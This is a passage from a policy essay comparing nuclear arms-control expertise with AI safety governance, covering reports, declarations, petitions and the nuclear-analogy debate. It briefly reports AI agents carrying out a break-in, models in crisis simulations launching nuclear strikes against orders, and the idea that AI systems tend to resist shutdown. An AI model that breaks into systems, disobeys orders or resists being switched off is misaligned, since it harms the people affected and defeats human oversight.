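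Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to support the report, but it also makes the report's effects hard to trace, because governments have no specific recommendations to accept or reject.

According to the press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the findings would inform discussions at the AI summit in India later that month. They may have done so, but the governments moved away from the concerns that had led them to commission the report. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the Bletchley declaration had concentrated on safety, while the New Delhi declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures",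 in line with the Trump administration's position. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the rejection of global governance as a theme of the American delegation's speech.

The evidence of indirect use is better. Bommasani and his co-authors cited the first edition when they made their case to California, so the assessment did inform a law, through another group of experts.

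The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader political base. An expert body advising the Secretary-General recommended creating it, according to Minkara's account for the UN's Washington information centre. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The vote was 117 to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

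The US government, whose companies lead the field, voted against the panel. The panel could still be useful, since Americans can read its report anyway. But it cannot yet get the two main rivals to accept a single technical account of the problem, as the Geneva experts briefly did in 1958.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a related difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Scientists need freedom from governments to be credible, but governments are more likely to use an assessment that takes account of politics. Climate scientists dealt with this by letting governments approve the summaries of their reports line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for a government to disown the result. Bengio's group gave its experts more freedom and got less commitment from governments.

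The panel released its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July 2026, five days before governments opened their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, urged leaders to act on it together and warned that "the cost of waiting is rising" (United Nations). Fudan University's commentary from Shanghai, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), emphasised that all 40 members, from every UN region, had written the report jointly. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes that summer's meetings as driving the two leading countries in AI further apart. It is too early to expect the panel's first report to have changed that.

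The Singapore Consensus, drawn up at a conference in April 2025, had the more modest aim of setting priorities for safety research. Researchers from American and Chinese universities and companies sorted the work they thought most urgent into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. They looked for work that competitors would want to share, as aircraft makers share information about accidents. This is a sensible way to choose topics, because a better method of detecting a faulty model helps everyone and gives away little competitive advantage. Governments would only have to provide money, and it is hard to establish whether any of them changed their research spending because of the list.

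### Warnings, from 2023 to Rome

In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. In May, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This may have helped prompt the British government to announce the Bletchley summit the next month, although the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had discussed AI's dangers with the heads of the leading companies before the statement appeared.

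Later letters called for more government action but achieved less. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures called for binding international limits on AI by the end of 2026 (The Hans India, *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN to Establish Binding Global AI*), but none existed by early December 2026. In July 2026 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, called for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects (Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026)).

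The warning with the closest ties to nuclear arms control came from Rome the same week. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) describes three days of meetings from 14 to 16 July on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo, which Pugwash helped to organise. More than a dozen laureates signed the resulting declaration, according to Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*. In the text, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), they asked for:

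- a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command and launch systems
- a rule that nobody should start fully automated self-improvement of AI without the means to monitor and stop it
- shared mechanisms, including verification, that would make a coordinated slowdown possible
- negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed time

Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reported a further appeal but no government action by September. In that appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (later more than 1,300) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

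Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had attended the Vatican meeting two weeks earlier, which may have encouraged them. But a more obvious cause is OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its own agents had carried out the break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that he then said the company might have to pace its development.

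The employees' statement was taken up more widely than the laureates' declaration. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it within a week, in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In September a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. The Center for American Progress argued in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that American officials should raise the idea with China. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Dario Amodei used the phrase in an essay, also in September, and policymakers had mixed reactions.

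In November, Anthropic delayed its next model, the most concrete step so far in the direction the employees wanted. It is hard to attribute the delay to the statement, though, because people who run Anthropic signed it and may already have intended to delay the model.

The Rome declaration ends with a line from the Russell-Einstein manifesto. That manifesto also failed to stop an arms race, but it led to the Pugwash conferences, which gave scientists a place to continue their debates. The Rome declaration calls for "expanded research and dialogue", but the laureates did not create a body to conduct it.

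### Two initiatives from governments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is voluntary (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

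Only days earlier, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this position even with Xi Jinping's. Basu presents the accord as the US government's response to a series of alarming safety failures. In this it looks like the 1963 hotline, which also came only after a shock. But the people who proposed the hotline could point to their own earlier papers, whereas nobody has shown that a particular group of experts supplied the accord's terms.

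Outside experts had little chance to comment on the administration's related work. Earlier that month Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies were still asking the president to publish the confidential framework under which the government reviews frontier models. The accord does include outside assessment, which both the California group and the European chairs had recommended. Experts help carry out the policy as auditors hired by the companies.

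In December the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to hire those auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work without settled standards to check against.

The British proposal is newer and vaguer. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

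Bengio's report, the EU code and SB 53 all deal with some of these subjects, so British officials had plenty of expert work to draw on. The overlap doesn't show that any of those groups prompted the proposal. The compact could still give experts an opportunity like the one the AI Act gave the European chairs, because someone will have to define "control" and diplomats are unlikely to manage it without help.

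### AI safety experts as a community

Several people have been involved in more than one of these efforts. Bengio leads the safety report, chaired part of the work on the EU code and helped to write the Singapore Consensus. Bommasani worked on both the California report and the EU code. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, worked on the California report and the Singapore Consensus and signed the employees' statement. Ideas spread from one text to the next through this overlap, so reports that reach the same conclusion may not be fully independent of one another.

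In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied four of this network's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in the long-term future and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, had merged with others into an "AI safety epistemic community". In their account, the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge reinforce each other, and its members have spread into companies, universities and policy organisations.

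This study examines how the community formed and does not assess whether it changed any policy. It suggests that AI safety experts meet Haas's requirement of shared values better than the nuclear arms controllers did. The weak point is again the agreed tests of validity. Researchers can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but a forecast that AI will escape human control is much harder to check in advance.

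AI experts as a whole do not share beliefs about cause and effect. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they clustered into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. The sample is small, and unfamiliarity may not explain their lack of worry, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

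### Draft rules did best, and rivals still lack a shared concept

Draft rules have the best record so far. Two groups wrote recommendations or rules, and within four months of their final reports California had a law and the EU an approved code. The comparison favors these drafts because officials with the power to act had requested them, while the warnings were mostly unsolicited and called for much more. Still, even an invited assessment such as Bengio's has led to less change than the invited drafts, probably because an official can adopt a paragraph more easily than a summary of the evidence.

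The most successful concept is the safety framework, a document in which a developer says in advance which dangerous abilities would make it add safeguards or stop. METR, a small nonprofit then called ARC Evals, helped to develop the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write their own, including Zhipu AI of China. The EU code and SB 53 soon made frameworks a requirement. Although both American and Chinese companies have accepted the idea, their governments have not agreed on it.

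"Loss of control" comes closer. It is one of the four compulsory risks in the EU code, SB 53 includes a model evading its developer's control among its catastrophic risks, and China's official AI Safety Governance Framework also covers the danger. But a shared name for a danger is less useful than strategic stability was, because each superpower could learn from Schelling's theory what to want from the other, including that the other's missiles be safe from attack. The idea of losing control gives Washington no guidance on how to treat a Chinese data centre. Pacing might, since it concerns what rivals do together, but so far it has spread mainly among American companies, legislators and campaigners.

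Governments have meanwhile agreed on some points without the experts' help. In September 2026 all the members of the G20, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that favours light, sector-by-sector regulation and advises against creating new agencies. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), adopted in North Carolina that month, opens with what AI could do for productivity and growth.

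## How far the nuclear precedent applies to AI

People use nuclear history as a template, as a warning and as a source of concepts. Nuclear arms control works as a template only if AI resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that made arms control succeed. A warning requires less similarity, because a plan that failed under easy conditions will probably fail under hard ones. A concept such as strategic stability requires even less, because it only has to help people ask a useful question, and the answer may be different for AI.

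Politicians often look for a precedent to follow, and they don't always choose arms control. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, recalls that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI. In February 2025, the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Comparing AI to the bomb can therefore persuade governments to build faster as easily as it can persuade them to hold back.

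An AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual template, would also copy that agency's compromises. Röhrlich, drawing on her history of the agency, notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create it. They chose the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Eisenhower also meant his proposal for the agency to make nuclear technology respectable and draw attention away from its military side.

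### A review of 43 works

Hatz's 2025 review is the broadest survey of how researchers use this history. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then checked their reference lists for more. The review included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. It excluded those that didn't engage seriously with a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI. The remaining 43 works fall into four problem areas.

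| Problem area | Nuclear material | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Wartime secrecy and the plans of the 1940s | Developers should not put off safety research until just before they build powerful AI, because secrets leak and rivals will be close behind |
| International security | Deterrence and arms races | Closely matched competitors are especially dangerous |
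| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms treaties | Inspectors can check chips more easily than software |
| Domestic safety regulation | Nuclear power safety and liability law | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a threshold set in advance |

Hatz's main finding is that several uses of the comparison do not require nuclear weapons and AI to be closely similar. Researchers can draw on nuclear history for a vocabulary for rivalry, examples of what to avoid, and evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. They can also learn from the differences by examining why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

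That is a good answer to critics who think a list of differences settles the matter. But the review's selection rules favour people who found nuclear history useful, because a critic who dismissed the comparison briefly or recommended nothing would not qualify. The English-only search also misses most of what Chinese and Russian researchers have written for domestic readers. Because the review maps what researchers have argued, it cannot show that any government made better decisions by following their advice.

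### The argument for copying the experts

The case for treating the nuclear experts as a template has three premises:

1. Expert groups helped to bring about nuclear arms control.
2. Researchers know which conditions let them help.
3. Those conditions hold for AI.

The historical evidence supports a modest version of the first premise, in which experts supplied ideas that politicians adopted partly for their own reasons. The second premise is less certain, because nobody can rerun the Cold War with one condition removed. The six conditions below plausibly mattered, but some may not have. If AI lacks one of them, experts might still succeed, but nuclear history gives less reason to expect it.

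If AI lacks a condition that nuclear arms control had, that can make it harder for experts to work out ideas and get governments to adopt them, or it can merely mean that an AI treaty has to differ from a nuclear one.

### Six conditions

Only four countries had tested a nuclear weapon by 1961. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. By December 2026 the best model with public weights was about three months behind the best closed one. This wider spread mostly affects treaty design, since an agreement among the leaders would soon have to cover many others. Experts still have two main governments to persuade, because the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

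The spread of models may also change which precedent fits. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer concluded that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes a lot of resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. Risky AI that many people can obtain is more like genetic engineering. With a gap of three months, a dangerous ability could move from Vermeer's nuclear category towards the genetic engineering one in that time, although running the largest models would still take a lot of hardware.

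Private ownership hurts the process more. Governments owned the bombs, so an adviser who convinced the president had convinced the owner. The head of an AI company can decide to release a model, which Gibbons compares to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the scientists on government nuclear programmes were.

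State ownership was less helpful than it sounds, though. Zaidi and Dafoe describe an American war plan of January 1946 that assumed the air force had 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven, because secrecy had kept the planners from knowing the real number. Private ownership also has an advantage for experts, because a company can change its conduct without waiting for a treaty, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model.

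The pace of change in AI is a problem for both the process and the treaty. Fourteen years passed between Schelling's paper on surprise attack and the ABM Treaty. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought AI to the attention of most governments, and an equal interval from then would end in 2036. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that governments took decades to build the nuclear non-proliferation system, which still has serious gaps, and that they are under pressure to move faster on AI.

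However, nuclear technology changed quickly while the experts were doing their best work. The United States and the Soviet Union went from the first atomic bomb to intercontinental missiles in under fifteen years. Experts can also work quickly when officials know what they want. California's working group, for example, finished in about nine months. Persuading a rival government to adopt a new idea is harder to speed up.

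Many writers think AI lacks a shared shock like Hiroshima. Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to say that the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and points out that several leading figures of the time thought nobody could stop it. Stalin responded to Hiroshima by speeding up his own programme.

Sputnik did more for American arms controllers than any other shock. The satellite hurt nobody, but it brought scientists into the White House. AI had a comparable alarm in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in, and the White House accord followed in September. So a similar process could happen with AI without a catastrophe. But Sputnik also helped to start a missile build-up, and an alarm about AI could lead governments to race harder.

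Disagreement about the danger of AI is probably the difference that most weakens the precedent. Strategists argued about how a nuclear war might start, but no one doubted what a bomb would do to a city. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks of AI as "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". AI experts disagree about whether people could lose control of advanced systems, so a president can find a distinguished scientist to support almost any policy. Misuse is a more promising subject for agreement, because researchers can test for it.

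Finally, leaders have to want advice, and AI experts are arguably better off in this respect than the physicists were at first. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after a meeting in October 1945. In 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin. No president wanted scientists as close advisers until 1957. Governments in California, Brussels and London have asked AI experts for help within a few years of ChatGPT's release.

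The demand is unreliable, however, because it can change with one election. Eoin McNamara credits experts with contributing to President Biden's October 2023 order, which required companies to undergo safety assessments, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This condition affects the treaty process, not the treaty's design.

### Is the nuclear comparison a mistake?

In 2019, Maas drew three lessons from nuclear history in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* The first two are that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised communities of experts can "effectively catalyze arms control". The third is that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", which complicated systems eventually produce however careful their operators are, so promises of human control are largely inadequate.

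"Catalyze" is an apt word, because a catalyst speeds up a reaction but cannot supply the ingredients, which here include politicians with their own reasons to act. By July 2026, the organisers of a new initiative were appealing in Arms Control Today to a "global epistemic community concerned with human survival". Concern for survival is a shared value, but Haas's definition of an epistemic community also requires shared beliefs about cause and effect, which AI experts mostly lack.

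Fujimoto and Benz see a larger role for AI researchers than Maas does. They cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one study tended to escalate, and some of the twelve models in a later study launched nuclear strikes against orders. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to lead in defining and measuring such dangers, which inspectors cannot yet detect in advance.

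Some defenders of the nuclear comparison give three reasons for it: the stakes are similar, nuclear arms control is the longest record of hostile superpowers building checks they could trust, and AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. The third reason supports using the comparison to explain the problem, but it is not evidence that the comparison holds.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn criticize the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They say that no input to AI can be withheld from others the way enriched uranium can, and they point to the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. They add that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI's value rises gradually with its performance. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the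 International Civil Aviation Organization.

A defender of the precedent can reply that this is mainly a case against copying non-proliferation, which tries to stop other countries from getting a technology. Arms control, as Schelling and Halperin defined it, is cooperation between rivals who already have the weapons. It does not depend on a scarce material. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their hotline without restricting access to any material or technology.

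Critics answer that any limit still has to apply to something separate from ordinary business. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI as harder to coordinate on most of them. These ratings are qualitative judgements, but the reasoning behind them is strong. Military and economic competition both push AI forward, so it would still advance if only armies or only companies agreed to hold back.

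The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which Fujimoto and Benz themselves discuss, supports the critics' case. Governments have never been able to agree on formal verification for it, because research is widespread, private companies are involved and most of the work has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify. They reply that such obstacles make the risks more urgent. That gives governments more reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show that they will reach one.

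Some critics make the nuclear case look easier than it was. Klyman and Piliero write that "hard lines" separate peaceful from military nuclear technology. Röhrlich replies that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved a dispute about where those lines were, and that governments had to negotiate them. Governments may be able to negotiate lines for AI too, but these would be harder to police, because nuclear inspectors at least have plants and materials to watch.

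Despite their criticism, Klyman and Piliero recommend several practices from the nuclear tradition. They want dialogue between the United States and China, and shared safety technology like the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They admire the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted how American and Soviet ships behaved near each other but not what ships either navy could build. They suggest adapting its rule on advance notice to cover dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

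The naval agreement was arms control by Schelling and Halperin's definition, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to. The critics have a stronger case than the defenders about limits on who may have AI, but a weaker one about rules for how rivals behave. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

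### One case, recorded by survivors

All these arguments draw on a single historical case, so Zaidi and Dafoe advise readers to learn less from its outcome than from the decisions officials made along the way, such as how they reacted to new information.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) partly avoids the problem of having only one case, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build a bomb. Comparing their programmes can show which obstacles stopped which countries. Ord still treats the history as a rough guide to AI, not an exact one. The programmes influenced one another, since British scientists told the Americans that their early approach to a uranium bomb would not work. The comparison is also limited to building the bomb, because there was only one Cold War in which to try controlling it.

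The absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence that arms control worked. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, although procedure required him to report an attack. If he had been wrong, or if a more obedient officer had been on duty, nuclear war might have followed even though the ABM Treaty was in force.

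The absence of a nuclear war during the Cold War is only weak evidence that arms control worked, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that arms control made a large difference and that it made none. Suppose also that the chance of avoiding nuclear war was 90% if it made a difference and 60% if it did not. Learning that no war happened should raise that person's confidence that arms control made a difference from 50% to only 60%, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. Fujimoto and Benz assume that arms control reduced catastrophic risk. They may be right, but they need evidence about particular crises and weapons programmes, not just the fact that no nuclear war happened.

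The written record is also uneven. Much of the evidence for the experts' influence comes from people who had reason to claim success. Groups that failed early may have left few papers.

Comparing AI with other weapons too helps with part of this problem. Scharre and Lamberth's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws on past successes and failures of arms control, and separates how much countries want a limit from whether they can make it work. Countries want limits more when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising and has little military value. *The Tragedy of Productivity* gives the example of chemical weapons, which armies found unreliable and hard to control. Advanced AI looks much more useful, so governments have less reason to give it up.

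But these comparisons mainly explain when governments accept limits. They do not show whether governments accepted them because of experts. To find that out, researchers would have to compare weapons that an organised group of experts worked to control with similar weapons that had no such group.
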